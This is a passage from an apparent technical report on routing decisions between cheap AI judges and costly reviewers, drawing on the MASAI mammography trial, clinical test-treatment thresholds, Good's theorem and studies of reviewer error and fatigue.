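People can at least read the programs and correct them. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent remove the bonuses for lists and headings, which lowered the share of changed verdicts to 14%. The correction was incomplete, because the formatted answer then won 53% of comparisons, up from 49%. Each program scores the answers separately, so their order had no effect, whereas swapping the order changed at least 40% of the language models' verdicts.

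### One radiologist or two

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each set of images. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could identify the examinations that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard reading or AI-supported reading.

In the screening method that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and for scores of 8 or more the system also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists always made the final decision about whether to recall a woman for further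 tests.

The router in this trial escalates cases to a second reading based on the risk of cancer rather than the AI system's uncertainty. This makes sense because a second reader is there mainly to catch cancers that the first might miss. The table shows what radiologists found among the first 40,000 women in the AI-supported group.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
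|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Examinations with a score of 10 made up 7% of the total but contained 85% of the cancers found. The developers had calibrated the scores to put about 10% of examinations at each level, so fewer were escalated than expected. The system failed to score 306 examinations, which received standard reading.

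Keeping one radiologist for the low scores allowed women to be recalled for symptoms they reported, such as a lump, which an image score cannot take into account. These symptoms led to about a quarter of recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of cancers found and the radiologists' workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

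| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its goal. This result doesn't establish that AI made interval cancers less common, although Lund University's headline refers to "fewer missed cancer cases".

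The increase in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338/420 for AI-supported reading and 262/355 for standard reading. Screening with AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light during the follow-up period. Finding them early may still help patients, but some might never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues raise this concern about *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. AI-supported reading found 68 of these and standard reading found 45.

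Routing alone is unlikely to explain why radiologists found more cancers, since most examinations had one reader instead of two. The scores and marks probably helped them notice suspicious areas. The trial tested routing and this assistance together, so a hospital that copied only the routing might get worse results.

All the readings in MASAI took place at one centre, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with two other prospective trials. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased cancer detection by 4%. In a Korean trial, where one radiologist normally reads each examination, AI support increased detection by 13.8%. Neither trial used a score to choose between one reader and two, and the review advises against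 using its combined estimate because the trials addressed different questions. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless already started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

### What counts as cost and as truth

The studies measure costs in different ways and compare verdicts with different reference labels.

| Study | Costly action | Main measure of cost | Reference label |
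|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Number of calls | Benchmark labels |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 | Fees | Benchmark labels, with some human checks |
| Huang and colleagues | A language model | Pairs judged per second | Preference labels, some from GPT-4 |
| MASAI | A second radiologist | Number of readings | Tissue samples and follow-up |

Uncertain inputs often take longer to judge, so counting calls can make a router look better than it is. On RewardBench, Xu and colleagues' system took 540 seconds when it escalated the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs, while random escalation took 541 seconds for 42.5% of pairs. In that equal-time comparison, the router was 90.6% accurate and random escalation was 89.1% accurate. The router's lead was therefore 1.5 points, down from 2.4 points when both made the same number of calls. Fees followed a similar pattern in Li and colleagues'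 study. The router escalated 31.5% of pairs, but its fees were 41.4% of GPT-6's full fee, and almost none of that was for JEV.

The same could be true of radiologists. Lång and colleagues estimated that AI support in the first 80,000 examinations saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 readings an hour, but they didn't measure the time. If high-risk examinations take longer to read, the real saving would be smaller. Counting readings also leaves out the price of the software and the cost of further tests and treatment. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, a modelling study of another AI product, includes costs and the length and quality of patients' lives.

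None of the four router studies assigns a penalty to errors, and Chow's rule needs that penalty to set a threshold. Li and colleagues instead allowed the router to lose up to two points of accuracy relative to GPT-6. MASAI similarly set a 20% margin for interval cancers.

The reference labels matter just as much. GPT-4 labeled two of the five datasets that Huang and colleagues used, so a judge could score well on them by sharing GPT-4's preferences. In Li and colleagues' sample of 240 HaluEval answers, JEV appeared to make 30 errors and GPT-6 32. After a human reviewer corrected the labels, the counts fell to 10 for JEV and 4 for GPT-6. The original labels would have made escalating these answers seem pointless, even though GPT-6 was the better judge.

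MASAI had the most direct evidence. The researchers confirmed cancers with tissue samples, then waited to see which women developed cancer after a normal result, so they could count the cancers missed in examinations that only one radiologist had read. The last women joined in December 2022, but the results on interval cancers did not appear until January 2026.

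## When is it sound to bypass the cheap judge?

The systems in the previous section consulted the cheap judge before deciding whether to escalate. Sometimes the router should go straight to the costly action, because no verdict from the judge could change the decision. Doctors make a similar choice when they treat a patient without ordering a test first, and much of the theory comes from medicine.

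### Two thresholds

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease that determine when a doctor should test. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the *testing threshold*, and should treat without testing if it is above the *test-treatment threshold*. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

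For a router, the test is the cheap judge, treatment is the costly action (here, a review), and withholding treatment means accepting the output. Suppose an output has probability p of being bad before the router consults the judge. Accepting a bad output costs L, and a review costs c. Suppose also that the judge is free, with sensitivity s and specificity t for detecting bad outputs, and that reviews are always right.

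| Policy | Expected cost per output |
|---|---|
| Accept without consulting the judge | pL |
| Consult the judge and review what it flags | psc + (1 − p)(1 − t)c + p(1 − s)L |
| Review without consulting the judge | c |

The three terms in the middle row are the cost of reviewing bad outputs, the cost of reviewing good outputs that the judge wrongly flagged, and the loss from misses. Each threshold is the value of p at which the middle row equals one of the others. The formulas are simplest in terms of the odds, p/(1 − p). The judge becomes worth consulting when the odds rise above

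c(1 − t) / (s(L − c)),

and stops being worth consulting when they rise above

ct / ((1 − s)(L − c)).

At the lower threshold, the loss from reviewing false alarms, c each, equals the gain from catching bad outputs, L − c each. At the upper threshold, the savings from not reviewing good outputs equal the extra loss from misses.

In the running example, a miss costs 20 and a review costs 1. The table shows how the useful range shrinks as the judge gets worse.

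| Sensitivity and specificity | Accept everything if p is below | Review everything if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 1.3% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 2.2% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 3.4% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% |

The range shrinks to a single point, Chow's threshold c/L = 5%, whenever s + t = 1, because the judge then flags good and bad outputs equally often. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1, for example, flags 90% of both, so it is no more informative than a coin flip.

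Suppose 10% of outputs are bad and the judge correctly labels 60% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones. A "good" verdict lowers the risk that an output is bad from 10% to 6.9%, which is still above the 5% threshold for review, so the router should send the output for review after either verdict. Reviewing only the outputs judged bad would give an average loss of 1.22 per output, compared with 1 for reviewing everything.

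Sensitivity and specificity affect the two ends of the range differently. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) discusses a molecular test for tuberculosis that has a specificity of 99% but a sensitivity of only 61% in HIV patients whose ordinary sputum test is negative. A positive result is therefore almost conclusive, while a negative one is weak evidence against tuberculosis. Suppose doctors should treat whenever the probability of tuberculosis exceeds 12%. Decroo and colleagues estimate that they should then treat without testing first once it exceeds 28%. The patients they considered had a probability of about 17%, so treatment was already justified, but testing was still worthwhile because a negative result could reverse the decision.

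A judge with the same error rates would be useful in the running example when p is between 0.09% and 12%. Because it rarely raises false alarms, it is worth consulting even when bad outputs are very rare. But it often misses bad outputs, so it is useless at base rates where a judge with both rates at 0.9 would still save money.

### A rapid test for malaria

The World Health Organization recommended testing patients with a fever in malaria-endemic countries and treating those who tested positive. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated whether nurses in rural Burkina Faso should follow this advice. They used data on 5,220 patients from earlier studies and counted everyone aged five or over as an adult.

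At first they considered only deaths. They assumed that treatment kills 1 patient in 10,000, which they thought was probably too high, and that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of young children and 0.14% of adults. Without a test, treatment is worthwhile if the probability of malaria is above the death rate from treatment divided by the death rate from untreated malaria, which is 0.3% for children and 7.1% for adults. With a rapid test, each threshold is replaced by two, which depend on the test's accuracy.

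| Patient | Season | Probability that malaria caused the fever | Testing is worthwhile between | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Dry | 3.2% | 0.08% and 3.1% | Treat without testing |
| Child | Rainy | 63.1% | 0.2% and 3.2% | Treat without testing |
| Adult | Dry | 1.7% | 1.8% and 89.9% | Neither test nor treat |
| Adult | Rainy | 25.1% | 3% and 60.9% | Test |

Testing was the best choice for only one of the four groups. Malaria is so dangerous for young children that withholding treatment is too risky even after a negative test.

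Both dry-season results depend on a difference of 0.1 percentage points, so a small error in the estimates could reverse them. A reversal would do little harm, because the two actions have almost the same expected cost near a threshold. The rainy-season result for children is much less sensitive to such errors.

Bisoffi and colleagues then added costs to the analysis. A test cost €0.71, the recommended drugs cost €1 for a child and €2 for an adult, and each death averted was valued at up to €3,150. At that value, the best action for children was still to treat without testing. For adults in the rainy season, the test cost more than it could save, and the recommended drugs were worth giving only if the probability of malaria exceeded 52.5%, so nurses should neither test nor give those drugs. An older drug combination cost only €0.14 and worked about as well in the area. Using it lowered the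 threshold to about 10%, so the best action was to give it to every feverish adult without a test. Reducing the cost of the costly action can therefore make it worthwhile to bypass the test, even if the test is as accurate as before.

### Good's argument for free evidence

The upper threshold seems to conflict with I. J. Good's proof, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), that looking at free evidence before a decision never lowers expected utility. If the judge is free, it isn't obvious how reviewing everything could be better than consulting the judge first.

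Pauker and Kassirer's formulas assume that whoever orders the test will follow its result. In the example with rates of 0.6, following the judge's verdicts costs 1.22 per output. Consulting the judge but reviewing every output anyway costs 1, the same as not consulting it. Good's theorem applies to a decision maker who can disregard the evidence in this way.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Suppose someone can choose among several actions A₁, A₂, … now, or first learn which of several possible results E₁, E₂, … is true. Choosing now means picking one action for all the results. Learning first means picking the best action for each result separately. The expected utilities satisfy

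Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ).

The left side is the expected utility of learning first. It can't be smaller than the right side, because a person who has learned the result can still take the action they would have chosen without it. The two sides are equal if the same action is best after every possible result, and otherwise learning first is strictly better.

With rates of 0.9 and 10% bad outputs, the best action depends on the verdict, and using the judge lowers the cost per output from 1 to 0.38. With rates of 0.6, review is best after either verdict, so the judge doesn't lower the cost. The thresholds therefore mark where free evidence stops being useful. By Good's theorem, free evidence never raises the expected cost.

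Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked in 1957 why people should prefer to act on probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell shows that Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey also proved a similar result in a note that remained unpublished for decades.

### Where the theorem's premises fail

Good's proof assumes that the decision maker maximizes expected utility, has a precise probability for everything relevant, and updates those probabilities in the standard way. It also assumes that the evidence costs nothing and that learning it doesn't change the available actions or their consequences.

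*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases that break these premises. In one, adapted from an example by Bradley and Steele, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the novel's villain is. The information is free, but it would make the novel less enjoyable, so the reader is right to refuse it.

In another case, a reliable predictor has prepared two boxes. If the predictor expected you to look out of the window before choosing, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. If not, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. You think both predictions are equally likely. Without looking, you would take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, then whatever you see outside, you will realize that the predictor probably expected you to look, and you will take the black box. From your present point of view, that box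 is worth only $0.50 on average. This calculation uses causal decision theory, which ignores what a choice reveals about things it can't affect.

Practical reasons to skip the judge usually involve the first kind of failure. The most obvious reason is the judge's fee. When 10% of outputs are bad, a judge with rates of 0.7 reduces the cost per output from 1 to 0.94, so it isn't worth consulting if its fee is more than 0.06. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about medical tests, which may not be worthwhile if they are expensive or harmful, even when the probability of disease lies between the two thresholds. Waiting for the judge can also waste time if the input will probably need escalation anyway.

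Showing a verdict to the reviewer can also affect the quality of the review. The reviewer at Anoki who marked the product wrong three times as often with the judges' findings on screen may have been influenced by them. If so, showing the verdict can make the review worse even when producing it is free. The simplest solution is to let the router use the verdict but hide it from the reviewer.

### When the probabilities are imprecise

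A team may be unable to give one precise figure for how reliable its judge is on a new kind of input. Some philosophers think a rational person in this position should use a set of probabilities instead. Good's theorem no longer holds in general when a person reasons with such a set.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from. You can bet that the marble will be black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't. The chance of black is exactly 50%, so the bet is worth 1 on average.

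Suppose you can first learn which urn the coin selected. That urn might contain any number of black marbles from none to ten, so the chance of black could now be anything from 0% to 100%. If you judge each option by its worst possible expected value, you will refuse the bet whichever urn it is, and receive nothing. You would therefore pay up to 1 in advance to avoid learning which urn was selected, even though the information is free.

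Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call it *dilation* when every possible result of an observation makes a probability less precise. A cheap judge can also cause dilation. Suppose 4% of outputs are bad, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal but could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. (Below 0.5, the judge is misleading, as some reward models are when style favours the wrong answer.) The risk that an output is bad is then between 0.5% and 5.9% after a "good" verdict, and between 2.7% and 27% after a "bad" one. Both ranges include the original 4%.

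A router that plans for the highest possible risk would review the output after either verdict, at a cost of 1. Without the judge, it would accept the output at an expected cost of 0.80. It would therefore accept an added cost of up to 0.20 to avoid a free verdict. A router that assigned equal probability to 0.4 and 0.9 would use their average, 0.65. It would consult the judge and follow the verdict, at an expected cost of 0.64.

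Bradley and Steele compare a person with imprecise probabilities to a committee whose members each have precise ones. Each member would want the evidence if they alone made the later decision. But the committee decides together, and if it always follows its most pessimistic member, every member can foresee that the evidence will lead to a worse result.

Their solution is a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better according to every probability in the set. They prove that this rule always allows gathering free evidence. Paying to avoid it is sometimes allowed too, but never required, and they argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) defends imprecise probabilities differently, by showing that people who have them can still value evidence in the sense of deferring to the opinions they would hold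 after learning it, even though they may sometimes pay not to learn it.

These replies defend the rationality of imprecise probabilities, but they don't settle whether a router should consult the judge or bypass it. If both are allowed, the team still has to choose one as the default.

### Known and unknown reliability

The right decision can depend on whether a judge's reliability is known to be low or is unknown. A judge that has scored 0.6 in tests on thousands of similar inputs is known to have low reliability, while one that has never been tested on inputs of this kind may be excellent or useless.

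When the judge's reliability is unknown, the expected cost of following it depends only on its average sensitivity and specificity, because the cost is linear in both. If 10% of outputs are bad and both averages equal x, following the judge costs 2.9 − 2.8x per output, which is less than the cost of reviewing everything if x is above about 0.68.

Suppose the judge's rates are 0.9 on familiar inputs and 0.5 on unfamiliar ones, and the router can't distinguish the two. Compared with a review, following the judge saves 0.62 if the input is familiar and loses 0.50 if it isn't. The judge is therefore worth using only if the input is at least 45% likely to be familiar.

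Worst-case reasoning ignores the probability that an input is familiar. The worst case is an unfamiliar input, for which following the judge costs 1.50, so a router that minimizes its worst expected cost will review every output unless the input is certain to be familiar. If 90% of inputs are familiar, this caution raises the cost per output from 0.49 to 1. But averaging can also raise the cost if the estimated probability is wrong. A team that thinks half its inputs are familiar will follow the judge, and if the true share is only 20%, its expected cost per output will be 1.28 instead of 1.

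The choice also depends on how "worst" is defined. A router could minimize its largest *regret*, the difference between its cost and the best policy's cost. Reviewing everything has a largest regret of 0.62, which occurs if the input was familiar, while following the judge has a largest regret of 0.50. The router should therefore follow the judge to minimize its largest regret, even though it should review everything to minimize its worst cost.

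The base rate of bad outputs can be uncertain too. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* analyses doctors who dislike not knowing the probability of disease. This dislike makes testing more attractive to them if they would otherwise withhold treatment, and less attractive if they would otherwise treat. Similarly, a cautious router that is unsure of the base rate would have more reason to consult the judge if it normally accepts outputs, and more reason to skip the judge and review the output if it normally reviews them.

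When a judge's reliability is unknown, reviewing some outputs directly can help a team decide whether to use the judge for the rest. Suppose 1,000 outputs arrive from a new source, and the judge's rates are either 0.9 on all of them or 0.5 on all of them, with equal probability. Following the judge throughout would cost 940 on average, and reviewing everything would cost 1,000. The team could instead review the first 100 and compare the results with the judge's verdicts. About 90 of those outputs should be good, and the judge would pass about 81 of the good ones if its rates are 0.9 but only 45 if they are 0.5, so the two cases are easy to distinguish. The team could then use the judge for the remaining 900 if it works and review them if it doesn't, for an average total cost of about 721. If the team already knew that both rates were 0.6, the same 100 reviews would not help it make this decision.

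### The support gate in the salmon study

Many systems receive a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A *support gate* separates them by checking whether each input is close enough to the judge's training data for the judge's scores to be used. In the earlier example, if half of all inputs were unfamiliar, a perfect gate would lower the cost per output to 0.69, compared with 0.94 for always following the judge and 1 for always reviewing.

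EcoTrust, the router Yu and colleagues designed for the salmon study, includes a support gate. The gate computes each day's squared Mahalanobis distance from the training data and treats the day as unfamiliar if that distance exceeds the 95th percentile for training days. EcoTrust then puts the risk that the model is wrong at 50% or higher, whatever the model's confidence.

With the study's penalties, this change always leads to a review, because a 50% risk means an expected loss of at least 50 reviews on a day the model calls safe and 1.5 on a day it calls warm. If the expert is always right, the loss on an unfamiliar day is exactly one review, however bad the model is. The gate needs no labels from the new place, so it can work from the first day. But it can't detect a change in how the measurements relate to water temperature if the measurements still look normal.

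Yu and colleagues first tested EcoTrust on later years at the original site, where most days were familiar. In this test, described earlier, EcoTrust cost 0.567 per day and Chow's rule cost 0.416. EcoTrust cost about the same without the gate, so the gate did not cause the difference.

Across 13 models, including the original, EcoTrust had a lower cost than Chow's rule for six. For a model deliberately made overconfident, the cost was 1.478 with Chow's rule and 0.566 with EcoTrust. Most of EcoTrust's advantage on overconfident models seems to come from correcting the confidence. A simpler estimator that used only the model's confidence and predicted class performed about as well as one that used all six signal groups.

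The researchers then applied the model to ten river stations without retraining it. Its predictions were wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, compared with 7.3% at the original site. The gate flagged every day at every station, so EcoTrust reviewed everything at a cost of 1 per day, which was the lowest cost of any policy at eight of the ten stations. Chow's rule reviewed only 8.2% to 35.6% of days because the model was still confident, and it never had the lowest cost.

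This shows that the gate is a safe fallback, but it isn't evidence that EcoTrust can identify risky days. A rule that ignored the measurements and reviewed every day would have made the same decisions at the same cost. The gate also treated two stations the same even though the model was wrong a third of the time at one and four-fifths of the time at the other.

The loss is low relative to automation because of the penalties and the model's poor accuracy. Each error adds at least 3 to the loss, so a model that is wrong on 33.6% of days has an average loss of at least 1.008 per day, slightly more than reviewing everything. A gate that always flagged its input would have beaten the unaided model at all ten stations.

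Testing whether a router can rank cases requires every policy to review the same number of them. Yu and colleagues did this with simulated reviewers who were right 95% of the time. When each policy had to review half of the days, the average daily cost across the stations was 1.773 for EcoTrust and 1.778 for Chow's rule. Full automation cost 1.865. EcoTrust's extra signals therefore made almost no difference to which days it chose.

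A less sensitive gate would not have helped, because the gate flagged all ten stations at every cutoff the researchers tried, from the 99th percentile of training days down to the 80th. One likely reason is that the inputs included river flow and water level, which can differ greatly between rivers. The study also covers only one kind of prediction, and several of the new stations had no warm days in the months tested. Calling every day safe at those stations would have been correct, though nobody could have known this without local measurements. Yu and colleagues conclude that a system whose gate sends everything to review needs local calibration before long-term use.

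### Conditions for a sound bypass

When the judge is bad, reviewing everything is sound only if the risk before consulting the judge is above c/L, or 5% in the running example. If only 2% of outputs are bad and the judge is no better than a coin flip, reviewing everything costs 1 per output, while accepting everything costs 0.40. In the malaria study, adults in the dry season were in this position, and the right decision was to skip both the test and the treatment.

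The costs used to set this threshold have to be roughly right. In a study described by de Rooij and colleagues, health professionals in Rwanda said they would treat a patient for tuberculosis if its probability was above 52.5%, but the harms and benefits they described implied thresholds between 2.8% and 11.9%. An error of this size can reverse a decision. For example, if 10% of outputs are bad and the judge has rates of 0.6, the router should review everything when a miss costs 20 but accept everything when a miss costs 4.

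The probability and the cost must also refer to the same event. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns against counting an outcome twice, once in the definition of a disease and again in its harm. Suppose 10% of a shop's replies contain an error, and a quarter of these errors lead to a complaint that costs 80. The shop can use the 10% chance of an error with its average cost of 20, or the 2.5% chance of a complaint with its cost of 80. Both give an expected loss of 2 per reply, so a review that costs 1 is worthwhile. If the shop combined 2.5% with 20, it would get an expected loss of 0.50 and wrongly skip the review.

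Bypassing the judge also requires that no output it could return, including a score, would change the decision. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that for tests that return a score, the standard thresholds recommend testing over too narrow a range of disease probabilities. These thresholds assume a fixed sensitivity and specificity, but a doctor can move the cutoff for a positive result as the probability of disease changes.

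For example, the shop whose faulty update made 40% of its replies bad had to review every reply, because its judge returned only "good" or "bad" and even the replies that passed were too risky. If the judge also returned scores that divided replies into the four groups used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule, the safest group would contain 49% of all replies, and only 1.6% of those would be bad. Accepting them would lower the cost per reply from 1 to 0.67. This judge would be useful when about 0.065% to 68% of replies are bad, instead of 0.6% to 32%.

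An input's unfamiliarity alone doesn't justify bypassing the judge either, because a judge can still work on inputs unlike its training data. If its rates on them were 0.8, following it would cost 0.66 per output when 10% are bad, and a gate that sent them all to review would cost 0.34 more per output. Similarly, EcoTrust's gate flagged every day at the Clearwater and Snake river stations, the two where EcoTrust wasn't the cheapest policy. A policy that learned from simulated expert decisions at the original site reviewed fewer days at those stations and cost less.

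A verdict that can't affect the current decision may still be useful. Decroo and colleagues note that the tuberculosis test also detects resistance to rifampicin, one of the main drugs, so doctors may need it for patients they have already decided to treat. When an input bypasses the judge, the review supplies a correct label to compare with the judge's verdict. If the judge is cheap, running it on these inputs without acting on its verdicts is an inexpensive way to measure its misses. A team that stops calling the judge altogether won't learn when the judge has become good enough to use.

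Finally, the costly action has to be reliable and available for every input that needs it. Having experts review every day at ten rivers is a safe fallback only if they have the time and are usually right.

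## What if the costly decision is also wrong or in short supply?

Most of the calculations so far assume that reviews are always correct and available, but real reviewers make mistakes and have limited time. A reviewer who is more accurate than the cheap judge on average can still make the system less accurate, because only the reviewer's accuracy on escalated cases affects the result.

### Break-even accuracy

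Suppose a router escalates a share q of all outputs. On those outputs, the cheap judge would have been right with frequency m, and the reviewer is right with frequency a. Nothing changes on the other outputs, so overall accuracy changes by

q(a − m).

Escalation raises accuracy only if a is greater than m, so the break-even point is the cheap judge's own accuracy on the escalated set.

In the salmon study, the router EcoTrust sent 44% of days to review, and the model was right on 93.05% of those days. Yu and colleagues tested the prediction with simulated reviewers. Accuracy was 92.7% without review, 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time. Review therefore helped only when the reviewers were more accurate than the model on the days they reviewed, as the formula predicts. This confirms the arithmetic, but the simulated reviewers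 made random errors at the same rate every day, and real experts may do worse on difficult days.

Reviewers who were right only 70% of the time would have lowered accuracy, yet they reduced the cost per day from about 2.62 for the unaided model to 1.99 because they caught some of the high-cost misses. When the router accounted for their errors, it escalated 36.8% of days and the cost fell to 1.56. Both costs are far above the 0.596 for full automation with an adjusted threshold, so these reviewers weren't worth using.

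The router adds the expected penalty for reviewer errors to the cost of a review. With penalties of 100 for a miss and 3 for a false alarm, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time raises the threshold for reviewing a "safe" day only slightly, from a 1% risk to 1.2%. The effect on "warm" days is much larger. Suppose a day is equally likely to be warm or safe. Calling it warm has an expected loss of 1.5. A review costs 1, plus a 5% chance of an error with an average penalty of 51.5, for a total of about 3.6. The reviewer would have to be right more than 99% of the time for any "warm" day to be worth checking.

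A reviewer's average accuracy is usually too high to use as the value of *a*, since routers tend to escalate difficult cases. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 was right on 90.0% of 4,850 judgments, but on only 75.0% of the 1,106 where JEV's confidence was below 90%. JEV was right on 67.7% of those 1,106, so escalating them raised accuracy on that set by about 7 percentage points. GPT-6's average accuracy would have suggested a gain of 22.

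### A weak judge with an imperfect reviewer

In the previous section, a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6 was useless when 10% of outputs were bad and reviews were perfect. Suppose instead that a review catches only a fraction *a* of bad outputs but never rejects a good one.

Reviewing everything then costs 1 + 2(1 − a), or 3 − 2a. If the judge screens outputs first, the reviewer sees 42% of them and catches a fraction 0.6a of the bad ones, so the cost is 0.42 + 2(1 − 0.6a), or 2.42 − 1.2a. Full review costs less only if a is above 0.725.

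| Share of bad outputs a review catches | Accept everything | Review what the judge flags | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 72.5% | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 60% | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| 30% | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.40 |

Of the outputs the judge passes, 6.9% are bad. Reviewing a passed output costs 1 and saves 0.069 × 20 × a on average, or about 1.38a. In general, an imperfect reviewer of this kind raises Chow's threshold from c/L to c/(aL), where c is the cost of a review and L the cost of a miss. The weak judge becomes useful again because it keeps the reviewer from checking outputs where a review would save less than it costs.

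This calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally good at catching the bad outputs the judge flags and those it passes. Suppose the reviewer still catches 80 of 100 bad outputs, but catches 57 of the 60 that the judge flags and only 23 of the 40 that it passes. Full review still costs 1.40, but reviewing only the flagged outputs now costs 1.28 instead of 1.46, which makes it the better policy.

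### Errors that both evaluators make

If both judges would give the same wrong verdict, escalating the case adds cost without correcting the error. On the 350 pairs from JudgeBench, Li and colleagues counted 75 errors by JEV and 24 by GPT-6, including 15 that both made. GPT-6 could therefore correct 60 of JEV's errors. Even a router that always picked a correct judge when there was one would get only 335 pairs right, or 95.7%, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6 alone.

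If the two judges' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 5 pairs. GPT-6 was wrong on 20% of the pairs that JEV got wrong, but only 3.3% of the others.

Shared errors are also hard to find, because the cheap judge may be confident about them. JEV reported 100% confidence on 2,332 of the 4,850 judgments and was right on 97.8% of those. GPT-6 was right where JEV was right and wrong where JEV was wrong on all but 2 of them, so escalating all 2,332 to GPT-6 would have left about 50 errors.

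Some of these apparent errors are mistakes in the reference labels. In the HaluEval sample that a human reviewer corrected, 24 of the 26 errors the judges seemed to share were label mistakes. A high rate of shared errors is therefore a reason to check the labels before switching to a stronger judge.

Combining the judges differently doesn't necessarily help. A voting panel has the same weakness and must call every judge on every item. Showing the first verdict to the second judge gives it more information but makes its errors depend more on the first judge's. A costly action that brings in new evidence, such as running the code or looking up the order, is more likely to catch an error that both judges would make from the text alone.

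### People who see only the difficult cases

Escalation changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first tested whether routers send people too many cases from rare classes. In a collection of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When three standard routers escalated about 10% of all images, they escalated 38% to 48% of that class.

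The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images as "smooth" or "non-smooth". A router had escalated all of the images. Some participants saw equal numbers of each type, while others saw a set in which 90% were one type. Average accuracy was 75% with the balanced set and 65–66% with the unbalanced ones.

The participants did worse on whichever type was more common. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when most images were smooth, 72% when the set was balanced, and 79% when most were non-smooth. In airport screening, by contrast, people tend to miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the unbalanced sets, switching to the other answer was more likely to be a mistake after a long run.

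The participants weren't experts, and nobody told them about the mix or whether their answers were correct, so trained reviewers might do better. But the result means that a reviewer's accuracy depends on the router as well as the reviewer. Suppose a cheap judge is right on 70% of the cases it escalates. A reviewer who scored 75% on a balanced test would seem better, but would lower accuracy if they scored only 65% on the real queue.

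### Fatigue and workload

Accuracy didn't decline over the 150 galaxy images, but professional reviewers work for much longer. *Errors in Radiology* describes a study of trainee radiologists on 12-hour overnight shifts. The last two hours made up 17% of the shift but had 29% of the major errors. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports a smaller effect in a comparison of day and night shifts. Major discrepancies rose from 0.13% during the day to 0.14% at night for X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT scans, and from 0.15% to 0.23% for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels.

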